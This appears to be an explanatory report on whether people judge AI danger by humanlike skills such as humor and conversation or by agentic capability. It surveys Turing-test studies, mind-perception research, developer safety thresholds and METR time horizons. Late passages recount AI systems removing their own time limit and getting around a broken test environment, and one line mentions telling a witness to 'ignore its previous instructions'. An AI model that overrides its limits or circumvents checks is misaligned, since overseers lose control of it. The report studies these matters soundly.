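# Whether people judge AI danger by humanlike creative skill or by agentic capability

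## The claim and the concepts needed to test it

People can judge how dangerous an AI model is from very different kinds of evidence. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for jokes, gets a run of weak puns, and concludes that a model this unfunny cannot be much of a threat. An evaluator, a specialist who tests AI models for abilities that could cause harm, gives the same model a set of hacking exercises. She is alarmed when it breaks into most of the practice systems. Both are right about what the model did, but the first person judged its danger by its humor and the evaluator by its hacking ability.

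It is unclear whether this pair is typical of the public and of evaluators, and some of the best experiments suggest that it is not. In this report, a folk marker is an ability, such as making a joke, that ordinary people take as a sign that a machine is intelligent or has a mind. A dangerous capability is an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, that evaluators test for because it could enable severe harm. Evaluators also measure agentic capability, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps, using tools, with little human help. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

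A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. Evaluators' test results help the developer decide whether a model has reached that level.

### Three claims in one

The idea that people judge AI danger by humanlike creative skill combines three claims, and each can be true or false without the others:

- The marker claim: people use humor, art and conversation as markers of machine intelligence.
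- The danger claim: those markers drive people's judgments of how dangerous a machine is.
- The mismatch claim: the abilities that evaluators flag as dangerous are different ones.

The marker claim could be true even if the danger claim is false. Someone may believe that a good joke takes real intelligence but still get their sense of danger from films, news of a cyberattack or worry about their job. Under the danger claim, weak jokes might reassure people and good ones might frighten them, and an experiment that detects one effect doesn't show whether the other exists. Telling a joke and exploiting a software flaw are different tasks, but the mismatch claim could still fail if the two abilities improve together. If every model that hacked well also joked well, the person with the chatbot would be using a rough but usable test.

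The claims also require different evidence. Researchers can test the marker claim by asking people what would convince them that a machine is intelligent. Testing the danger claim requires an experiment in which only some people see an AI show a humanlike skill and everyone then rates the danger. Evidence on the mismatch claim comes from the evaluators' own tests and from comparing many models' scores on many abilities.

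### Lovelace, Jefferson and Turing

People were arguing about what a machine would have to create to count as thinking before electronic computers existed. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. She allowed that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form it could work on, so she did not count composing music as originating something. She also warned that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake.

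In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves traces how Lovelace's objection reached the mathematician Alan Turing a century later. In 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree protested in The Times against the phrase "electronic brain", because it would suggest to lay readers that the new computers could think for themselves. Hartree later found that Lovelace had already made the point, and he quoted her in a 1949 book. He conceded that engineers might one day build equipment that learns, though no existing machine did so.

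In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons of England, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. Jefferson doubted that any mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. When The Times asked Turing for a response, he said he did not think even sonnets marked a limit for machines, and joked that another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

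Turing (1950) replied more fully the next year in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. An interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden players and tries to tell which is which. A machine takes the place of one player and does well if the interrogator is wrong about as often as when both players are people. Against Jefferson, Turing argued that nobody can inspect another being's feelings, so anyone who insists on doing so must doubt other people's minds too. In practice, people politely assume that everyone thinks. Teachers already use oral examinations to check whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of its sonnet. The machine replies that the line would not scan.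 The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants that comparison. Turing thought that if a machine could keep this up, Jefferson would no longer dismiss its performance as an easy contrivance.

Turing replied that Lovelace had reasoned from the machines she knew. If any digital computer could originate something, then a universal computer like Babbage's could mimic it, given enough storage and speed. He also answered the related complaint that machines never do anything really new. He said no one can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow out of what others taught them, and that machines often took him by surprise. He expected critics to say that the creative act lay in his surprise and not in the machine, and he admitted that this led back to the argument about consciousness.

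The same paper includes having a sense of humor in its list of things that people said a machine would never do, along with falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and learning from experience. Turing observed that people usually offered no support for such statements. He suspected that they were generalizing from the ugly, single-purpose machines they had seen.

The history of conversation as a marker is less obvious. Turing had used chess for years as his example of machine intelligence, though in a 1948 report he judged that learning languages would be more impressive because it was "the most human of these activities". He was still using chess in a seminar in October 1949, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that a machine can play chess automatically because people can specify the game's rules. Gonçalves suggests that Turing switched from chess to conversation in response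 to this criticism and Jefferson's call for sonnets. Gonçalves reconstructs this explanation from seminar minutes and later recollections, but it fits the account of Turing's student Robin Gandy, who remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda. On this reading, Turing chose conversation partly because he expected it to impress people.

These exchanges show that the marker claim described some people well in 1949, but a dispute among professors at British universities is poor evidence about the public. A survey is the right way to test the marker claim, because the claim is about what people believe. Turing thought it absurd to use an opinion poll to settle what "think" means, but that is a different question. The dispute also offers little evidence on the danger claim, because Jefferson made writing a sonnet a condition for calling a machine a mind, not for fearing it.

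### Perceived minds and measured abilities

Jefferson asked for both a poem and the feeling behind it. Psychologists have since found that people separate feeling from other mental capacities when they think about minds. Psychologists call the attribution of mental capacities to another being or thing "mind perception".

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, ran an online survey about 13 characters, among them a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain, or one personal judgment, such as which character they liked more. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to calculate which of 18 capacities had ratings that rose and fell together across the characters. The capacities formed two groups. Perceived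 experience, the attributed capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, pride and joy. Perceived agency, the attributed capacity to plan, choose and control oneself, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

God is the clearest case of a being high on agency, since respondents credited God with much agency and little experience. People see animals the opposite way, as capable mainly of experience, according to a later paper by Wegner and co-workers quoted in MindBlog's *Distortions of mind perception in psychopathology* (2011).

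The two dimensions went with different moral judgments. Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would more deserve punishment for causing a death, and the answers followed perceived agency closely (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and perceived experience only weakly (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency. The survey did not measure how dangerous a character seemed, and its 18 capacities did not include humor or art. Communication belonged to agency, while most of the feelings on Jefferson's list would belong to experience, so a machine that chats fluently might change people's impressions differently from one that seems moved by its own poem. The respondents were volunteers who answered long before modern chatbots existed. Other researchers have since proposed schemes with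 one, three or five dimensions, though the two-dimensional pattern has held up in work on robots.

"Agency" and "agentic" are easily confused here. In mind perception research, "agency" means an observer's impression of an entity. When evaluators call a model "agentic", they are describing its performance, which they test by giving it tools and a long task and recording how far it gets. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) measured the impression in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*. They asked 975 people in the United States to rate AI systems and other entities from 0 to 100 on two questions about agency: how far the entity can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. Participants saw a name, a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity. Of the 14 AI systems, Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, received the highest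 agency rating, about the same as a chicken's. Participants did not watch Cicero play as part of the survey, and the rating would be an equally valid record of their opinion if Cicero had played badly.

A person could therefore give a low agency rating to a chatbot that completes a day-long hacking task unaided. People might also credit a system with plans and self-control it lacks because it has a confident manner or a humanlike body. An experiment showing that people fear machines they see as high in agency therefore links fear only to perceived agency. Researchers can find out whether perceived agency matches agentic capability only by measuring both.

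### Realistic threat and identity threat

Fear of AI also takes more than one form. Turing noticed a mixture of fears in what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. He traced this hope to the wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation and in no danger of losing their "commanding position". Someone with this wish may dread what machines could do to people or dislike the thought that people are no longer special.

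Psychologists who study relations between human groups have names for these two concerns, and robot researchers have borrowed them. *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) treats robots as an outgroup, meaning a group that people see as separate from their own. It defines a realistic threat as a perceived threat to safety, jobs or resources, and an identity threat as a perceived threat to what makes humans distinct, for example when a robot blurs the line between person and machine. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory*, a 2018 study of prejudice, explains that under this theory a perceived threat has real consequences whether or not it is accurate.

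A portrait painter who sees a fine portrait by an AI model may expect to lose commissions, which is called a realistic threat. Or she may have a secure income but feel that painting no longer sets humans apart, which is called an identity threat. She can have either reaction without the other, and neither requires her to think that the model could hurt anyone.

For this reason, researchers measure the two threats with separate questions. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?*, a 2022 study of patients' willingness to accept AI medical care, measured realistic threat with questions about doctors losing work and medical graduates struggling to find jobs. It measured symbolic threat, some papers' term for identity threat, with questions about whether AI care would overlook what was unique in the patient's own condition. A patient could agree strongly with one set and reject the other.

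Yan (2026) notes in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* that symbolic threat covers values as well as identity, and that threat to human uniqueness is a narrower concern within it. A result about "symbolic threat" may therefore have little to do with machines that paint or joke.

The two threats often rise together. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) found that a video presenting robots as autonomous increased both. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) suggests that this overlap may explain the mixed findings about which threat matters more, because correlational studies cannot separate the two. It varied each threat independently, but with simulated agents rather than people.

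Even a clear finding of realistic threat is not enough to test the danger claim, because the category covers jobs and resources as well as physical safety. Someone who expects AI to take their job can score high without imagining a cyberattack or a weapon. The score is relevant to the danger claim only where researchers report answers about safety separately from answers about work.

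## What people name as the signs of a mind

The marker claim is the easiest of the three to test, because researchers can ask people what separates a human from a machine or watch what people rely on to tell the two apart. They have done so with a one-word game, rating scales and live conversations. None of these studies measured how dangerous people think a machine is, so they do not test the danger claim.

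The studies also cover different questions about minds. Someone can say that love makes us human without believing that a machine would need love to be intelligent. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish between believing that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, has emotions or consciousness and believing that it can reason and plan.

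### One word to prove you are human

McCoy and Ullman (2018), in *A Minimal Turing Test*, reduced Turing's imitation game to a single word. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine standing with a smart robot before a judge who could not see either of them. Each would give the judge one English word, and the judge would use the two words to decide which of them was human. The one judged human would live, and the other would die. Participants could type any word.

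Of the 1,089 people who completed the survey, 936 passed the attention checks and had not taken a related survey before. They gave 428 different words. The most common was "love", which 134 people chose, or about one in seven. "Compassion" came next with 33, then "human" with 30 and "please" with 25.

McCoy and Ullman used software to group the words into ten clusters by meaning, based on which words tend to appear together in a large body of text. The four most common words each formed a cluster of their own. The largest of the other clusters contained bodily functions and profanities (196 people), followed by life and death (169) and faith and forgiveness (140). Smaller clusters covered emotions, food, and nonhuman agents such as dogs and robots.

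Three raters also compared the words with the two dimensions of mind perception, experience (feeling) and agency (planning and thought). Asked for one word to prove they were human, 40% of participants gave a word that most raters related to experience, and only 7% gave one that most related to agency. The raters often disagreed, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is wide.

Few of the 936 people named humor or art, and at most 25 used each of the words "humor" and "creativity". That seems to count against the claim that people treat such traits as signs of a mind, although the second half of the study makes this less clear.

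In that half, new participants acted as judges. McCoy and Ullman took the most common word from each of the ten clusters and tested all 45 possible pairs. Each judge saw one pair and said which word they thought a human had given. The analysis covered 2,084 of the 2,405 judges who completed the survey. On average, 70% of the judges who saw a given pair chose the same word. "Poop" did best overall, "love", "mercy" and "compassion" also did well, and "robot" did worst.

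McCoy and Ullman suggest that "poop" won because it provokes amusement, whereas a word like "compassion" only refers to a feeling. They suspect that the stronger profanities from the first study might have beaten all ten words. They proposed this explanation for the win after seeing the results, and it rests on one taboo word. If it is right, though, the number of people who wrote "humor" understates how much humor matters as a marker, since a contestant can be funny without mentioning humor.

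Their mathematical account of the game explains why some obvious words failed. It gives each word *w* a strength, F:

F(*w*) = P(*w* | human) / P(*w* | robot)

A word's F is the probability that a human would say it divided by the probability that a robot would. Suppose contestant A says *a* and contestant B says *b*. If A is the human, the probability of hearing those two words is P(*a* | human) × P(*b* | robot). If B is the human, it is P(*a* | robot) × P(*b* | human). The first product divided by the second is F(*a*) / F(*b*), so a judge with no other information should pick the contestant whose word has the higher F. A good word is therefore one that humans are likely to say and robots are not. "Human" does badly because a robot could easily think of it. It was the third most common choice among contestants, but judges seldom believed the contestants who said it. Apart from "love", a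 word's popularity with contestants was a poor predictor of its success with judges.

Contestants in the game were guessing what a judge would believe and what a robot would fail to think of, without being told how clever the robot was, so their answers don't simply list what people think minds contain. The threat of death probably also affected their answers, and may explain "please" and "mercy".

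### What counts as essential to being human

Rating scales let people judge each trait without having to choose between them. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin used them in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) traces the idea to people's reactions when the program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go. People sounded defensive and began talking about what AI still could not do.

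Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten were "shared" with AI, such as using logic, remembering things, using language and communicating. The other ten were "distinctive" to humans, such as holding beliefs, being moral, feeling love, having a personality and having a sense of humor. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a small margin for the shared attributes and a large one for the distinctive ones.

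The two lists support part of the marker claim. People saw humor as setting humans apart, but even before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar, they thought machines could use language and communicate. Neither list includes making art. Other researchers have measured "anthropocentric creativity beliefs," which *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) describes as the conviction that creativity is unique to humans and is the essence of being human. People hold this conviction to different degrees, so art is probably a strong marker for some and a weak one for others.

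In the main experiment, half of about 800 participants read an article about advances in AI, and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher, a shift that Santoro and Monin named the "AI Effect". In later studies, they checked whether the shift came from thinking about a nonhuman thing in human terms, or from participants guessing what the researchers wanted to see. They also found that a brief mention of AI's progress was enough to produce the effect.

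In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Santoro and Monin report that participants considered logic, memory and language no less essential than before, although the researchers had expected these shared attributes to lose importance. Learning that machines were good at logic instead led people to put more weight on beliefs, desires and relationships.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025), a later set of experiments, found that people rated capacities such as planning, communication and thought as less essential for humans relative to robots after reading that robots had a high level of agency. In the first experiment, 240 people on a Chinese survey platform were split into three groups. One read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, one read that robots still had very little, and one read nothing. All of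 them rated seven capacities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 in the high-agency group, 5.01 in the group given no text and 5.20 in the low-agency group. A second experiment, with 350 people, repeated the result for agency but found no change for capacities of experience, such as having desires.

The different scales may explain the conflict with Santoro and Monin's result. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, whereas the later scale made people choose between humans and robots. Someone who has just read that robots plan well could move toward the robot end without thinking that planning is any less essential to being human. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found a related pattern. After exposure to language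 models, people considered the attributes of mind less unique to humans but rated their own minds more highly.

### Which machines seem to have a mind

Ladak and colleagues asked people more directly what kind of mind particular AI systems have. Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, ranked first among the AI systems for perceived agency, with a score of 39 out of 100. Among the 12 other entities in the survey, an adult human scored 94 and a rock 4. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, also ranked near the top among the AI systems. Both scored higher than ChatGPT and two other chatbots, and exceeded the image generator DALL-E by a wider margin.

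This evidence suggests that strategic play, rather than the ability to chat or make pictures, makes a machine seem best at planning and self-control. Cicero negotiates with other players in words, so its high score alone could reflect either conversation or strategy. AlphaZero does not converse, which points to strategy. However, the wording of the survey also favored the game players. Participants read that Cicero could "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies" against the best human players, and then rated how well it could make plans and work towards goals. The description of DALL-E mentioned detailed and unique visuals, which have little to do with that question. The order might have been different if Ladak and colleagues had asked how intelligent or creative each system was.

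The AI systems ranked differently on perceived experience than on agency. Jennie, a robotic puppy built for companionship, scored highest among them for experience, at 17 out of 100, but lowest of all for agency. Participants credited even Jennie with much less feeling than an ant.

The survey questions most relevant to danger were two about morality. Respondents rated how wrong it would be for an entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Tesla's self-driving car had the highest combined score among the AI systems, while Cicero's was fairly low. These scores measure blame, though, and a person can hold a car responsible for a crash without expecting it to crash.

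### What people look for in a conversation

The Turing test shows which signs people use when a machine imitates a human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran it with modern language models. They first reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), then published them with an additional experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

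In each game the interrogator chatted with both players on a split screen for five minutes, then gave a verdict and a reason for it. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and they played 1,023 games. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

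The table gives each AI system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. A system that nobody can tell from a person would score about 50%.

| AI witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
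| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat its human competitors in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute version with 205 new participants to answer the objection that five minutes is too short. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

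The interrogators' questions are better evidence of what people treat as signs of a mind than the win rates are. In 61% of the games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or personal details. In half, they probed social and emotional qualities, including opinions, feelings, experiences and humor. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge or reasoning questions Turing had expected, such as chess problems. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's style of language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), and some said they could just tell.

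Being too capable could even make a witness seem like a machine. One interrogator judged a witness human because it did not know something "that any AI should know", and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. ELIZA won some of its games because interrogators thought it too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) reports that players of an earlier online game, "Human or Not", also took politeness as a sign of a machine. More than 1.5 million people played that game, chatting for two minutes with a single partner. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that they identified the partner correctly in 68% of games, but in only 60% when it was a bot. The success of "poop" fits this pattern, since people seem to expect machines to be well behaved.

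The signs people choose do not always work. Any current chatbot can talk at length about love, which may be the most popular proof of humanity. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's games. They suggest that such questions are easy for language models because their training data contains so much writing about matters like being in love. Interrogators did better when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either.

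Humor's contribution is less clear. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), Jones said that well-prompted models can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans", and Bergen stressed that they won by making humanlike mistakes. But the persona changed all of these things at once, so to isolate humor, researchers would need to compare two versions of a witness that differ only in how funny they are.

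Two smaller studies from 2026 suggest that the basic result extends beyond English and one-on-one comparison. *Cultural Competence in Context* reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, though only 36 people completed it. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and the people still sometimes mistook models for humans.

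Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. Interrogators compare each witness with their ideas of how people and AI behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen also point out that a model able to pass could help criminals trick people into giving up information. The interrogators themselves never said whether they found a convincing machine more threatening than a clumsy one.

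In the interviews reported in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), participants mostly associated humanlikeness with advanced capabilities, though some thought that even a superintelligent AI would be fundamentally nonhuman. Someone who holds the majority view could still identify the machine in a Turing test by its suspiciously good general knowledge, so judges' verdicts in these tests don't show that people see humanlike machines as less advanced.

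### Moving goalposts

Language models routinely pass casual versions of Turing's test, but few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense (*RogueAI*, 2026). According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) from CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, although the test's focus on humanlike intelligence still influences debate.

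In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people keep naming what would convince them that AI is truly intelligent, then remain unconvinced when AI does it. Turing proposed conversation. In the 1970s some scientists proposed chess, but when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people dismissed it as mere search through possible moves. In the 2010s several AI scientists chose the Winograd schema, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and a language model soon solved that too. People then turned to art and poetry. Once models could produce both, critics said the models were only blending what humans had already made.

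Alexander offers three explanations: mimicking intelligence may be easier than anyone expected, people may have egos too fragile to admit that a machine is intelligent, or "intelligence" may always look like search or pattern matching once someone can see how it works. He accepts all three to some degree and leans toward the last.

Others have made the same complaint. *The Eternal Robot* (2020) describes a tradition in AI research of no longer counting an ability as intelligent once an algorithm achieves it, and gives face recognition as another example. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that people who reserve a special status for human creativity may end up defending an "ever-shrinking list of qualities" that machines still lack.

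But it can also be reasonable to drop a test after learning that it was a poor one. If "human" and "robot" in McCoy and Ullman's formula are replaced with "intelligent" and "unintelligent", success at a task is strong evidence of intelligence only if unintelligent systems rarely succeed at it. Before there were chess computers, every strong chess player was a person who could also do many other things. Deep Blue could only play chess, so chess turned out to be weaker evidence than people had supposed. The Turing test has the same weakness. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, a rule-following program from the 1960s did about as well as GPT-4o did when it was given no persona, so a win cannot be a reliable sign of intelligence.

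Some critics never accepted the tests. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the philosopher Ned Block, who argued long before today's models existed that a system could produce humanlike outputs without any genuine cognitive processing. Someone who agreed with Block then and doubts chatbots now is applying the same standard.

This defense works only if there is an independent reason to call the successful machine unintelligent, such as Deep Blue's narrowness. If the only reason is that it is a machine, the critic has assumed the conclusion, and no test could change their mind. The defense is also weaker when a system passes many different tests instead of just one. Alexander similarly says that each advance tends to look like a trick when considered alone, but that dismissing every advance in a long series looks like moving the goalposts.

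He may not be describing how ordinary people behave. His examples come from scientists, philosophers and commentators in different decades, and the people who proposed chess as a sign of intelligence may not be the ones who were unimpressed by Deep Blue. Santoro and Monin's experiments come closer to testing his claim, but support it only in part. Participants gave more weight to the attributes machines lacked, as he would predict, but did not give less weight to those machines had acquired. They were also rating what is essential to being human, so their answers don't show what they would have accepted as proof of machine intelligence.

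Alexander extends the argument from signs of intelligence to signs of danger. He writes that in 2010 people would have called an AI dangerous if it lied to users, did things its makers never intended, edited its own code to gain power or hacked its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done some version of each, and every case looked dull when examined. An "AI scientist" built by the Japanese company Sakana removed its own time limit, but it was a coding system that treated running out of time as an error to fix. Testers told OpenAI's o1 model to hack into a file. The exercise was broken, and the model got around the problem through a badly configured part of the computer. Alexander imagines a future in which everyone knows that AI models try to escape and copy themselves, and people treat it as one more job for the cybersecurity staff.

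Alexander does not think the calm reaction was simply a mistake, since it would have been silly to fear that GPT-4 had turned evil because it invented journal references. But he says this makes it hard to settle in advance on a sign that should alarm people. The danger signs on his list concern deception and unsanctioned action, which are closer to what evaluators test for than jokes, poems or pleasant conversation. The list is his own recollection, and he writes for readers who follow debates about AI risk, so it cannot show which signs the wider public would have named.

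## What evaluators test, and how it relates to humor, art and conversation

Alexander wrote his list of danger signs from memory, but the companies that build the most capable AI models publish theirs in safety frameworks. Each framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organization that tests advanced AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework. The frameworks are good evidence on the mismatch claim because the companies commit in advance to what they would treat as dangerous.

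### The abilities with thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research and the ability to get around human oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting it by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still used the existing thresholds to judge a new model that September.

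| Capability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | One critical level and a lower "tracked" level, both also covering nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
| Undermining human control | One threshold | Under study | One tracked level |
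| Manipulation or persuasion | None | None | One critical level, labeled exploratory |
| Humor, art or fiction | None | None | None |

At OpenAI, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. Anthropic's column has a gap for hacking because Anthropic limits this policy to the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority. It deals with other concerns, including hacking, elsewhere.

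The bottom row supports the mismatch claim for humor and art. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which capabilities to track show why creative skill is missing. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability only if there is a plausible path from it to such harm and evaluators can measure it. The harm must also be impossible to cause in the same way with 2021 tools, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It is hard to describe a path from skill at humor to harm on that scale. Humor is therefore missing from the list because of how OpenAI defines severe harm, not because OpenAI tested funny models and found them safe.

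### How the thresholds are worded

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. It can reach the lower High threshold by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets.

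Anthropic's two weapons thresholds differ in whom the model would help. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns a well-funded team trying to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if the team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

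These definitions measure the difference a model makes, so each needs a baseline. OpenAI compares the model's help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A chatbot that repeats a textbook would not meet any of these definitions, even if the conversation sounded alarming.

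A model reaches Google DeepMind's higher level for automated AI research if it can fully automate "the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

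Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one, which is a stronger condition than doubling one year's gain. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years in one would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic worries about this because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner.

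The thresholds for cyberattack and research depend heavily on agentic capability, since they describe a model that finishes long, difficult work alone. But a novice might get help with biological weapons through ordinary conversation with a chatbot, even though the danger comes from the expertise in its answers.

Some biology tests use this format. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialties. A high score shows that a model can answer troubleshooting questions, but not that a beginner with the model's advice would succeed in a laboratory.

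### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work a model can do alone. METR first finds out how long people take to do tasks that a skilled person can do at a computer, such as writing code, debugging a system or running an experiment. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, METR paid its human testers extra for speed or success. Testers failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

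METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful testers' times, which gives a slow tester less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, and the ordinary average is two and a half hours.

Next, METR gives the same tasks to AI models. The models have no time limit and fail only by submitting a wrong answer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The curve can be written as:

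P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so the time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 1, the formula predicts that it will succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person half an hour and 20% of tasks that take a person eight hours. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, and the model itself may finish a two-hour task in minutes. It is also not the length of the longest task that anyone should trust the model with. With the same β, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person three hours or less.

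In the original results, GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes, and o3 had one of nearly two hours. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the leading measured model was Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. That is over 14 times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released about a year before Opus 4.6. Doubling every seven months would have increased the horizon a little more than threefold in that time.

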